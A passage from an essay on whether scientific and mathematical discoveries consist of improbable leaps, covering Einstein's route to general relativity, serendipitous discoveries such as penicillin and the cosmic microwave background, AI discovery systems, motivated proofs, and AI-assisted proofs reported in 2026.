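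The change was nevertheless conceptual in Kuhn's sense. Renn (2004), in *The Relativity Revolution from the Perspective of Historical Epistemology*, compares it with what Einstein did in 1905. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had used a quantity called local time as a mathematical aid, and Einstein reinterpreted it as the time that moving clocks measure. In 1915 he reinterpreted the Christoffel symbol, which had also been a mathematical aid, as a representation of the gravitational field. In both cases most of the formulas stayed the same while their meaning changed. Reinterpreting one existing symbol can therefore produce a large change of meaning.

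The mathematician David Hilbert's work offers some evidence of how likely someone other than Einstein was to complete the last stage. Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on the *Entwurf* theory in the summer of 1915 and presented his own field equations on November 20, five days before Einstein presented his final ones. But the theory in the page proofs of Hilbert's paper still restricted the choice of coordinates, and Renn concludes that Hilbert's key insight came only after he had seen Einstein's publication. This suggests that a brilliant mathematician could get close to the final theory within five months once Einstein had set up the problem.

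The earlier steps are harder to explain. Norton points out in his guide to the notebook that the metric appears suddenly at the top of a page, with nothing to show how Einstein arrived at it. A few pages later, Einstein works out a result from classical physics, that a body sliding freely on a curved surface follows the shortest path. This closely resembles the new theory's account of falling bodies, so analogy may have made the metric a natural idea. But Renn writes that Einstein's colleagues were amazed when he replaced Newton's single gravitational potential with such a complicated object. Introducing the metric may have been the most surprising step in Einstein's search, and the notebook, the most detailed record of that search, begins just after it.

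Physicists could also have arrived at curvature in another way. Janssen's *'No Success Like Failure . . .'* describes a more conservative theory by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, who treated gravity as a field within special relativity. In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that this theory also connects gravity with curved space and time. Pitts (2016) notes that Einstein's physical strategy used ideas similar to those particle physicists later used to derive his equations. These alternatives make curvature look less like a unique inspiration, although Einstein himself helped to find the first, and the particle physicists already knew the equations they were deriving.

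Part of the leap may therefore lie in Einstein's choice of problem and his persistence with it. In 1907 he decided to extend relativity to accelerated motion, and he worked on this for eight years while other physicists grew more sceptical. Such persistence need not be very improbable. A physicist with a 30% chance of dropping an unfinished project each year has about a 6% chance of continuing for eight years, a surprisal of roughly 4 bits.

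It is harder to know which problems are worth the effort. Einstein spent much of his later career looking for a theory that would unify gravity and electromagnetism, without finding one. Even his reasons for pursuing general relativity were partly mistaken, since he hoped to make all motion relative and the finished theory doesn't. Janssen attributes Einstein's success partly to his willingness to give up philosophical aims when they conflicted with sound physics, such as the conservation laws. He could reliably check his work against those laws even when his larger aims misled him.

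### Large, sudden and improbable changes

People who call a discovery revolutionary may mean that it had large effects, that it felt sudden, or that it contained an improbable step. Stories about science often combine these three, but none of them implies the others.

General relativity explained Mercury's orbit and led to predictions about the bending of light, gravitational waves and the history of the universe. Yet the change of definition that produced its equations was small, and by October 1915 Einstein was probably quite likely to make it.

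A change can also feel sudden without being improbable. Aristotle's physics bewildered Kuhn until, more or less suddenly, he understood it. In *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, another chapter of his book, he compares scientific revolutions to learning to see a familiar situation as a new whole. For example, a photograph of particle tracks looks like a mess of broken lines to a student but a record of familiar events to a physicist. With training, physics students regularly learn to see such photographs as physicists do, so the change is highly probable for them even if it feels abrupt.

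An improbable step can be slow and have no obvious effect at first. Einstein's commitment to extending relativity may be an example, since it took eight years to produce the general theory.

Kuhn's evidence is strongest for large effects and sudden changes of perception. But his theory also implies that revolutionary ideas may be less improbable than they look, because scientists in a crisis consider proposals they would normally dismiss. Suppose each of 100 scientists independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of thinking of a certain idea in normal times and a 1 in 100 chance during a crisis. The chance that at least one thinks of it rises from 1% to 63%.

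General relativity fits this explanation only partly. Newton's gravity conflicted with special relativity, and several physicists worked on the problem. But no series of failed predictions forced them to consider curved space and time. As Norton points out, Einstein had little new experimental evidence to guide him, and his most important empirical clue, that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, was centuries old.

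## Accidents, anomalies and who notices them

Einstein had few new observations to work with, but some discoveries begin with an observation that nobody expected. A mould kills the bacteria on a dish, or an antenna picks up a hiss with no obvious source. In such cases the improbable part may be the observation itself, and the researcher may only need to respond as any well-prepared colleague would.

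### Serendipity and its types

Horace Walpole coined the word *serendipity* in 1754 from a tale about three princes of Serendip, who kept discovering things they weren't looking for. Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discoveries, brought the word into social science in the 1940s and later wrote a history of it with Elinor Barber. Merton called an observation serendipitous if it was unexpected, didn't fit existing theory, and mattered enough to prompt a new one. He thought Walpole's meaning was too narrow, because an accident can also help people find what they are looking for.

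In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) collected 118 examples of serendipitous discoveries, starting from Merton's papers. He sorted them by whether the researcher was trying to solve a particular problem and by which problem the discovery solved.

| Type | Was there a target? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Yes | The same problem | After a decade of trying to make rubber withstand heat, Charles Goodyear let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
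| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Eduard Buchner wanted to extract proteins from bacteria, and found that yeast extract ferments sugar without living cells |
| Bushian | No | An existing problem | A patient taking an antihistamine for hives mentioned that she no longer felt sick when travelling |
| Stephanian | No | A later problem | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later used the idea for safety glass |

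A long search can make a lucky accident likely. If Goodyear worked 300 days a year and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a useful accident each day, he had a 95% chance of at least one over ten years.

### Where the probability is lost

An accidental discovery has four stages: the event happens, someone notices it, someone pursues it, and someone explains it. By the chain rule,

P(discovery) = P(event) × P(noticing) × P(pursuit) × P(explanation),

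where each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened. If the first factor is tiny and the others are large, the discoverer was lucky but did nothing unusual.

Even the first factor depends partly on the researcher's habits. Many biologists had measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light, always under the same lighting. Two less careful researchers sometimes left their dishes near a window and found that daylight changes the survival rate. The physicist Max Delbrück called this the principle of "limited sloppiness". Barry Marshall's laboratory threw away culture dishes after two days if nothing had grown, and for months he failed to grow a stomach bacterium. He succeeded when the dishes stayed in the incubator for five days over an Easter holiday.

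Noticing can be the rare step. In Yaqub's account, about 500 people attended a lecture at which William Ramsay made his newly discovered gases glow, and only Georges Claude saw that they could be used in a commercial lamp. One in 500 is a surprisal of about 9 bits. But others may have had the idea without acting on it, and such stories are not very reliable. Merton suspected that many were exaggerated or invented, and Yaqub required only that his examples be plausible.

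### Penicillin

In September 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming came back from a holiday and found a mould on one of his dishes, with the bacteria around it dying. Moulds often contaminated such dishes, but this effect was unusual because penicillin mainly kills bacteria while they are growing, so the mould had to establish itself before the bacteria grew.

Fleming was well prepared to notice it. A few years earlier he had found lysozyme, a substance in tears and mucus that dissolves some bacteria. He also liked to make pictures out of bacteria of different colours, so he was used to looking closely at how they grew.

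Other people had seen moulds suppress bacteria. The physicist John Tyndall described the effect in the 1870s, and in 1897 a French medical student, Ernest Duchesne, reported that a *Penicillium* mould protected animals from infection. Hardly anyone followed up on Duchesne's result, though it was worth investigating even if his mould may not have made penicillin.

Fleming published his discovery of penicillin in 1929. It was unstable and hard to purify, and he mostly used it to keep unwanted bacteria out of his cultures. About ten years later, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began studying it at Oxford as part of a survey of natural substances that kill bacteria. In May 1940 they infected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci. The four given penicillin survived the night, and the other four died.

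Most of the delay therefore came after the famous accident. Each decision to drop penicillin was reasonable for someone who couldn't purify it, and Florey and Chain found it through ordinary reading of the literature. The rarer step may have been committing a skilled team to a substance others had given up on.

### The cosmic microwave background

The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. It reaches Earth from every direction, with a temperature of 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories found it by accident while trying to measure radio waves from the halo of gas around our galaxy, according to Physics Today's *…and to Penzias and Wilson for 3 K cosmic background* (1978). Their antenna picked up more noise than they could account for. They spent a year ruling out causes, including radio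 signals from nearby cities and pigeons nesting in the antenna, as the Nobel Prize site's *Robert Woodrow Wilson* recounts.

At least four people had already measured the same radiation. The table draws on *The Cosmic Microwave Background*, *Cosmology* (2026) and *The Beginning and Evolution of the Universe* (2007).

| Observer | Date | Temperature | Why it led nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew McKellar | 1940 | 2.3 K, from molecules in space | Nobody had yet predicted the radiation |
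| Émile Le Roux | 1955 | 3 ± 2 K | Nobody realised what it meant |
| Tigran Shmaonov | 1957 | 4 ± 3 K | He had no explanation, and few people cited his paper |
| Edward Ohm | 1961 | 3.3 K more than expected | The excess was about as large as the possible error |

Shmaonov emphasised that the signal was the same in every direction and at all times. According to *Shadow in the Galactic Center* (2025), his supervisor couldn't explain the signal but told him to publish because it might be very important.

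It was reasonable to ignore most of these measurements individually. If the ranges are standard errors, then with no radiation Le Roux would have measured 3 K or more about 7% of the time, and Shmaonov 4 K or more about 9% of the time. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Prof. Dr. Robert W. Woodrow Wilson > Research Profile* puts Ohm's error at about 3 K, and that of Penzias and Wilson at less than 2 K. The average of the three earlier radio measurements, weighted by precision, is 3.3 ± 1.5 K, and chance would produce an average at least that high only about 1% of the time. This assumes that the errors were random and independent of each other, but an antenna's errors may be neither random nor independent.

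Theorists also missed the evidence. George Gamow's students had predicted background radiation of about 5 K in the 1940s. Fred Hoyle knew of McKellar's measurement but used it against Gamow's theory, which he thought implied a much higher temperature. Wright points out in *A Century of Cosmology* that Hoyle overlooked a published calculation compatible with the measurement. In the Soviet Union, Yakov Zel'dovich read Ohm's paper and wrongly concluded that any such radiation must be colder than 1 K. *The exploration of the unknown* (2009) attributes the Soviet theorists' misreading to a mistranslation.

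Penzias and Wilson didn't know about the prediction either. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton told them what their noise might be. The group was already building an instrument to look for the radiation, and it confirmed their result within months. So by 1965 somebody was likely to discover the radiation soon. For most of the previous 25 years, the difficulty was that the people with the measurements didn't have the theory, and the theorists misread the measurements or didn't know of them.

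### How laboratories treat unexpected results

Famous accidents are a biased sample, because people rarely retell the odd results that came from a dirty test tube. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar avoided this problem by recording the weekly meetings of leading molecular biology laboratories. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analyses 12 meetings at three of these laboratories, covering 165 experiments.

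| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 417 | |
| Results that contradicted the scientists' predictions | 223 | 53% of all results |
| Unexpected results that scientists first blamed on the method | 196 | 88% of unexpected results |
| Unexpected results that they followed up | 154 | 69% of unexpected results |
| Unexpected results that occurred again | 84 | 55% of those followed up |
| Repeated results that they then explained with theory | 51 | 61% of those that occurred again |

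Unexpected results were slightly more common than expected ones. The scientists usually suspected a mistake, such as the wrong incubation temperature, because they knew from experience that mistakes were common. Once a result recurred, they mostly offered theoretical explanations. Kuhn's anomalies, which threaten a whole paradigm, are much rarer than the small surprises these laboratories dealt with every week.

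The team found a similar pattern among 32 students, who judged whether a red pill made patients happy. The students gave less weight to strong evidence if they had read that the pill had no plausible way of working, but this bias shrank as they saw more patients.

In these laboratories, following up an unexpected result had a surprisal of only about half a bit. The figure may be too low for science in general, since these were leading laboratories and the recordings include only results someone thought worth bringing to a meeting. Quickly repeating an experiment is also a much smaller commitment than spending a year on an antenna.

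### AI systems that look for surprises

Some AI systems look for surprises deliberately. *AutoDiscovery*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Agarwal, Majumder et al., 2025), starts with a dataset and no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data, and uses the result to propose others. AutoDiscovery scores each hypothesis by its *Bayesian surprise*, the KL divergence of the model's belief after the test from its belief before.

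The system measures belief by repeatedly prompting the model to classify the hypothesis as true or false. Suppose 2 of 10 responses are "true" before the result is included in the prompt, and 9 of 10 are "true" afterwards. With a uniform prior, the average belief is 25% after the first ten responses and 55% after all 20. The Bayesian surprise is about 3.5 bits. The system counts a finding as surprising only if the average crosses 50%, as it does here.

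Surprisal measures how improbable an observation is, while Bayesian surprise measures how much it changes a belief. Every frame of television static is extremely improbable but teaches the viewer nothing. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system that seeks out prediction errors can get stuck on such noise. Bayesian surprise largely avoids this problem because noise does little to change beliefs.

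AutoDiscovery spends more of its tests on lines of inquiry that have already produced surprises, while still trying neglected ones. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with graduate training in science or engineering agreed with 67% of its judgments that a finding was surprising. When the search instead used the model's direct answer about whether a hypothesis was surprising, they agreed with 11%. But they rated the results of both methods about equally interesting and useful, so surprising findings weren't necessarily more valuable.

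AutoDiscovery also overcounted surprises, because it measured the model's initial belief without showing the model earlier findings. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) gave the model the most relevant of those findings, and the number of surprises fell by about 37%. They then changed the search to skip hypotheses that earlier results already implied and to favour ones unlike those already tested. This produced about 31% more findings that were still surprising given earlier results.

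A test on breast cancer data suggests that AutoDiscovery depends heavily on people. In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues report that the system's first 100 hypotheses yielded nothing clinically useful. An oncologist then spent about four hours writing short comments on 26 of them, and the system tested 500 more. One of these tests showed that lobular tumours had more active immune checkpoint genes than the more common ductal tumours. Lobular tumours make up roughly 15% of US breast cancers, according to Ai2 (2026), and doctors had thought them unlikely to respond to immunotherapy.

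The difference also appeared in a second group of patients, although it was small, with median scores of 5.54 and 5.48 for one of the genes. Laboratory tests found more of the relevant immune cells in 12 lobular tumours than in healthy tissue, but didn't compare them with ductal tumours. Earlier studies had already suggested a similar difference. The oncologist's comments may not explain all of the improvement, because the second run also tested five times as many hypotheses.

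Searching widely also produces false alarms. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) reports that users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses with AutoDiscovery by the end of May 2026. If all of them were false and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about 2,300 would still appear true.

AI systems can also overlook surprising evidence they already have. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs by research agents. In 68% of runs, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The newest of the three models tested dates from 2025, so current ones may do better. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reversed the evidence in ten tasks about genes, and agents often kept to what they already knew. The same agents followed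 the data when the gene names were replaced with meaningless codes. Knowledge can therefore prevent a system from noticing an anomaly, as well as help it notice one.

### Surprising observations and unusual responses

A mild optimizer has to stay close to its base distribution of actions, but this doesn't limit what it may observe. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an observation o, and a trusted scientist who saw o would take action a half of the time. If D is the scientist's probability and Q is the optimizer's, the density ratio for seeing o and then taking a is

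[P(o) × Q(a given o)] / [P(o) × D(a given o)] = Q(a given o) / D(a given o).

P(o) cancels because the world supplies the observation in both cases. If the optimizer always takes a after seeing o, its density ratio is only 2, although the scientist would see o and take a just once in 20,000 experiments. A language model can respond to a surprise in this way without retraining because, as Amayuelas and colleagues explain, a new observation changes only the text the model works from.

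Pursuing an anomaly that most people would dismiss can have a high density ratio. If the trusted scientist would follow it up once in 100 times and the optimizer always does, the ratio is 100. The ratio would be about 1.4 for a quick check of the kind that Dunbar's laboratories made 69% of the time. Density ratios multiply over a sequence, so a long pursuit can be a large departure even if each decision to continue is ordinary.

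The choice of experiment also has a density ratio. A system that runs a strange experiment to look for a surprising result has departed from its base distribution before it observes anything.

A new kind of observation can also make the base distribution less reliable. A model trained on records of what careful scientists did has to extrapolate if none of them ever saw anything similar. Staying close to the model's predictions is then weak evidence of staying close to what a careful scientist would do.

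## Whether proofs can be found through natural steps

Mathematicians don't have to wait for a chance observation. A proof states its steps explicitly, and a computer can check the finished argument without any experiment. This makes mathematics the clearest field in which to study whether discoveries consist of ordinary steps. It is also a hard test of the idea, because a mathematician halfway through a proof often can't tell whether her approach will work.

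A result can look like progress towards a proof without bringing one closer. In August 2026 Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but it improved on earlier results by proving that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts. Even 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because there could still be exceptions that make up a vanishing share of the zeros. Perfect squares, for example, make up a share of whole numbers that falls towards zero as the numbers get larger, yet there are infinitely many of them. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis.

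A useful step in a proof can also look like a setback. In their 2024 work on possible exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis, Maynard and Larry Guth chose not to simplify a sum in the standard way, which left them without an easy way to bound it. In an interview quoted by Hasnain, in *‘Sensational’ Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers*, Maynard says the move "at first sight looks completely stupid". It helped only later in the argument.

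### Steps that seem to come from nowhere

The mathematician George Pólya recalled in *How to Solve It* (1945) that as a student he could follow the solutions in lectures and books but couldn't see how anyone had invented them. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, calls steps that seem to come from nowhere rabbits out of hats. He thinks they usually have an ordinary origin that the author has left out.

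Here is a short example. The claim is that some run of five consecutive whole numbers contains no primes. A textbook might prove it like this:

*Let x = 720. Then x + 2 is divisible by 2, x + 3 by 3, x + 4 by 4, x + 5 by 5 and x + 6 by 6. So none of the numbers from 722 to 726 is prime.*

The proof is correct, but the reader has no idea where 720 came from. A *motivated proof* presents the argument so that she can see the origin of each idea:

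1. Leave x unspecified, and try to make x + 1, x + 2, x + 3, x + 4 and x + 5 all non-prime.
2. Take one of them, say x + 3. A simple way to stop it being prime is to make it divisible by 3, which happens if x is divisible by 3.
3. The same idea works for x + 2, x + 4 and x + 5. It fails for x + 1, because every number is divisible by 1. So drop x + 1 and add x + 6 at the other end.
4. Now x has to be divisible by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Multiplying these together gives 720.

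In the motivated version, nobody has to guess 720. This version also shows that x = 60 would work, giving the run from 62 to 66, and that the method works for runs of any length.

Gowers and his group plan to collect about 1,000 proofs of this kind, as he explains in *Creating a database of motivated proofs*. Contributors will build each proof from a fixed set of moves. One move, used in step 1 above, is to introduce a *metavariable*, an object that the prover will choose later, once she knows what it has to satisfy. She may also recall a known theorem, drop a hypothesis to see whether it matters, or try a special case. To keep out unmotivated steps, the software won't let contributors type in formulas. They can only select expressions already on the screen, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions.

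It is hard to decide what counts as obvious. Gowers's rule of thumb is that recalling a theorem is obvious if ChatGPT suggests it among its first few answers to a prompt that doesn't give it away. He asked for results that might help to show that a function takes the value 1 somewhere, and the second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem, the one he wanted. This comes close to defining an unsurprising step as one with high probability under a trusted base distribution, in this case a language model's. The standard will shift as models improve, and Gowers expects to need moderators for cases where a model's suggestion is itself a rabbit.

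A motivated proof shows that a result can be reached without a single enormous leap, but not that anyone was likely to find the whole path. The contributor usually knows the proof already and can choose moves from the menus that lead to it. Someone who doesn't know it needs another way to tell which moves are worth making.

When he announced the database, Gowers expected language models to struggle with research problems because they learn from papers that leave out this reasoning. He thought they would have to repeatedly guess an object and check whether it worked. He now thinks they are more capable than he did then. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) describes the model producing PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him.

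### What language models were good at in August 2026

In early August 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved ten major open problems. One was to construct a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations can't approximate. Another concerned colouring the lines that join every pair of points in a set. With two colours, any six points must include three joined by lines of a single colour. A model proved that as the number of colours grows, the number of points needed to force such a triangle rises faster than exponentially. A few days later, Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he hadn't necessarily expected to see this second problem solved in his lifetime.

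He noticed that the most famous results by language models were nearly all examples or counterexamples, including these two and the answers to the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay from the same month, attributes the other successes to existing techniques that experts didn't know or hadn't thought of using. It mainly illustrates counterexamples with the one to the Jacobian conjecture, which was quick to check but hard to find among so many possibilities.

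Gowers rejects the explanation that models are good at statements beginning "there exists", because logical form is a poor guide to what a mathematician has to do. Vinogradov proved that there exists a number N beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes, but nobody would describe him as having found an example of N. Nearly every hard proof also involves finding something, if only an intermediate statement that follows from the hypotheses and implies the conclusion.

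His own explanation is about methods. Language models know a great deal of mathematics, and they can afford to fail many times. They should therefore do best where the way to succeed is to try many ideas, none of them especially new, until one works. He lists eight ways of finding an example and guesses how well they suit models:

| Way of finding an example | Gowers's guess |
|---|---|
| Try standard examples one after another | Suits models |
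| Build the object in stages, meeting one requirement at a time | Suits models |
| Pick the object at random and show that it probably works | Suits models, unless the probabilities need a new idea |
| Show that almost every object works | Suits models |
| Combine standard examples using standard constructions | No guess |
| Leave the object unspecified and collect requirements | People may have an advantage |
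| Try to prove that no such object exists, and see what goes wrong | People may have an advantage |
| Guess, diagnose the failure, and guess again | People may have an advantage |

The last three need what he calls a "nose", a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere. Suppose a proof takes 12 steps, with ten options at each. That makes a trillion paths, too many to try if each takes a minute of computing. A mathematician who can reliably rule out seven of the ten options at each step has 531,441 paths left. When a proof takes many steps, a modest ability to discard bad options can matter more than a large gain in speed.

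Gowers had the impression that models lacked this sense. Instead of answering his question, ChatGPT 5.6 Pro would often describe a reduction to a narrower one. This sounded promising until it had happened five times with no visible progress. He suggested that models might never have needed to learn to prune because they could search so fast, and that developers might penalise them in training for exploring too many dead ends. He thought the gap might not last, and expected his essay to be mainly of historical interest before long.

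He also cites experts' reactions. They were often amazed that a model had solved a problem, but decided on closer inspection that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it with the right small hint. But a small hint can provide most of a discovery if it picks out the right approach from many plausible ones and leaves the expert only routine work.

### The cap-set proof

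Gowers said he would accept that models had cleared the hurdle if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem did.

In the card game Set, each of the 81 cards has four features with three options each, and three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A collection with no sets is a *cap set*, and the largest has 20 cards. Mathematicians wanted to know how large a cap set can be with n features and 3^n cards. Before 2016, the best upper limit was only slightly lower than 3^n/n. In 2016, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt lowered it to about 2.756^n. With 1,000 features, the old limit allowed a cap set to contain roughly a thousandth of the cards, and the new one allows less than one part in 10^36.

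The proof is short. In a version that Terence Tao gave soon afterwards, it runs as follows:

1. Write each card as a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and do all arithmetic modulo 3, so that 3 counts as 0. Three different cards x, y and z form a set exactly when x + y + z = 0 in every position.
2. Let F(x, y, z) be 1 if x + y + z = 0 and 0 otherwise. For cards in a cap set, F is 1 only when x, y and z are all the same card.
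3. F is a polynomial. It is the product, over all n positions, of 1 − (x_i + y_i + z_i)², because modulo 3 the square of 1 or 2 is 1.
4. Multiplied out, each term of F has degree at most 2n. At least one of x, y and z therefore contributes degree 2n/3 or less. There are at most 2.756^n ways to make such a low-degree part, so F splits into at most 3 × 2.756^n simple pieces, each of them a function of one card times a function of the other two.
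5. By a result from linear algebra, a function that is non-zero only when all three cards are the same needs at least as many pieces as there are cards. The cap set therefore has at most 3 × 2.756^n cards.

Each line is easy to check, and step 3 may even look inevitable, but Gowers writes that the method was utterly different from anything he had thought of trying. Most earlier work had used Fourier analysis, which measures how evenly a set is spread. The polynomials came from a paper by Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pach on a closely related problem. Gowers complains in his post on motivated proofs that the polynomials appear in that paper's first lemma with almost no explanation.

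Ellenberg and Gijswijt independently adapted the argument in Croot, Lev and Pach's paper to cap sets within weeks of its appearance, so the last step was quite probable for an expert who had read the paper. The improbable step, if there was one, came earlier, when Croot, Lev and Pach decided to use polynomials in this way. Even they were adapting a method that had already solved other problems about finite spaces.

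### Natural, findable and probable

A step is *natural in hindsight* if a reader who already knows it can see why it belongs there. It is *findable by search* if someone can feasibly test enough candidates to reach it. It is *probable at the time* if someone in the discoverer's position would often have taken it. People tend to use evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

Suppose a proof needs one function out of 10,000, the function works for a simple reason, and testing a candidate takes a minute. The step will seem natural to someone reading the proof, and a computer will find it within a week by testing every candidate. But a mathematician with no reason to prefer any of the functions has a 0.01% chance of picking the right one first. If each test took a year, the step would seem just as natural to the reader, but it would be practically impossible to find by search.

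An expert who says that a model's approach was not very novel is mostly describing how the steps look in hindsight. Gowers's remarks about trying many ideas are about search. Neither measures how likely a step was at the time, and that likelihood determines whether a system that stays close to ordinary mathematical behaviour would have taken it.

### From the August attempt to the Riemann proof

Claude's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis was a large search run through a single conversation between one person and a coordinating copy of Claude, which lasted 54 hours over three days. Anthropic reports that the coordinator did almost no mathematics itself. It wrote briefs for other copies of Claude and usually included a forecast of how each attempt would turn out. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 agents to vet its approaches.

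The briefs also required a control case, a function resembling the zeta function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. An argument that would also prove the hypothesis for the control must contain a mistake. This gave the agents some of the early feedback that mathematics usually lacks, since they could reject a bad approach before finishing it. The check is a crude substitute for a sense of which approaches are promising, because an argument can pass it and still lead nowhere.

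Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* follows one of these agents. It received its brief at 21:29 and wrote out its main argument in one go at 23:48, after about 37 minutes of almost no output. It then listed ways the argument might be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new", and the coordinator replied that its starting assumption was that the result was wrong. The model judged the result improbable after producing it, so its opinion of a result is evidently not a measure of how likely it is to produce that result.

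The November proof came by a different route. In a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers, mathematicians had proved an equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis long ago. Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof in the late 1960s. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, he built a polynomial that has a zero of high *multiplicity* at every solution, meaning that each solution counts as a zero many times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros counted this way, so if each solution counts five times, there can be at most 20 solutions.

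Multiplicity is defined using derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's explanation that a chain of theta lifts can be used instead, with each lift standing in for some multiplicity. In Stepanov's argument over a field with q elements, the multiplicity is roughly √q, so the chain of length √X that Claude proposed is the natural counterpart for a sum of length X. The analogy makes the chain's length easy to motivate, but not the use of theta lifts.

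Alpöge guided much of the work from his simplified setting to the real problem. On October 6 OpenAI had published an argument that he recognised as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, and he reached the full result 41 days later, on November 16. He also says that he has little mastery of some of the theory the proof needed, and that Claude supplied it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts these months of expert-guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. The proof is therefore weak evidence that models have learned to pick promising directions themselves, since a person who was good at this was choosing the direction.

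Most of the ideas in the Riemann proof seem to be known already. Tao's initial impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and other fields. Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. He did so automatically, partly by file name, so his figures are rough. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest of the five. These results fit a proof that combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Experts described OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, similarly. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques that proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis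 of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

The Riemann proof is already starting to look more natural, at least in part. Alpöge had expected others to simplify it quickly, and by November 25 a version of about 76,000 lines existed, less than 0.5% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks of both versions. A week later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis from a bound on an average over certain primes.

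But Holtz doesn't derive the arithmetic part of that bound, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a draft from November 22, reduces its main inequality to 13 hypotheses that it leaves unproved. The Lean proof is complete, so the gap is only in the explanation. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes the proof as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood transformations, and the gap is in the estimate. The transformations now look natural, but mathematicians can't yet say that about the estimate.

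Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37, a move by the program AlphaGo in 2016 that startled expert Go players. The proof may also pass Gowers's cap-set test. It settled a question on which people had made only partial progress, and a rush to understand it followed. The test also requires a new method that comes to seem beautiful and natural, and whether the proof provides one depends on what mathematicians find in the estimate.

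### Other proofs from November 2026

In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials that take n bits as input and give a value between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if a polynomial of degree d varies substantially from one input to another, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on its value. The minimum size of that influence depends only on d, not on n. No single bit has much influence on the average of a million bits, but this is consistent with the conjecture because the average is nearly always close to 0.5 and so hardly varies.

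The conjecture matters because such polynomials describe the outputs of quantum algorithms. If there is always an influential bit, an ordinary computer can read that bit, find the next influential one, and soon predict the quantum algorithm's output. Quantum computers would then have no exponential advantage, on most random inputs, in how much of the input they need to read.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced the result on November 6. PSI (Physical Superintelligence) is a startup whose research system ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. Swayne (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that experts have since read and understood it. He had expected the conjecture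 to be true, and in 2019 he had written about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. The proof was easier to follow than to find, since specialists could understand it within days after failing to find one for 17 years.

People contributed less to the ideas behind a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. In a network where each link has a weight, such a tree connects all the points with the smallest possible total weight. Computer scientists had wanted an algorithm that makes no random choices, uses the weights only by comparing them, and takes time proportional to the number of links. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one on November 23. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

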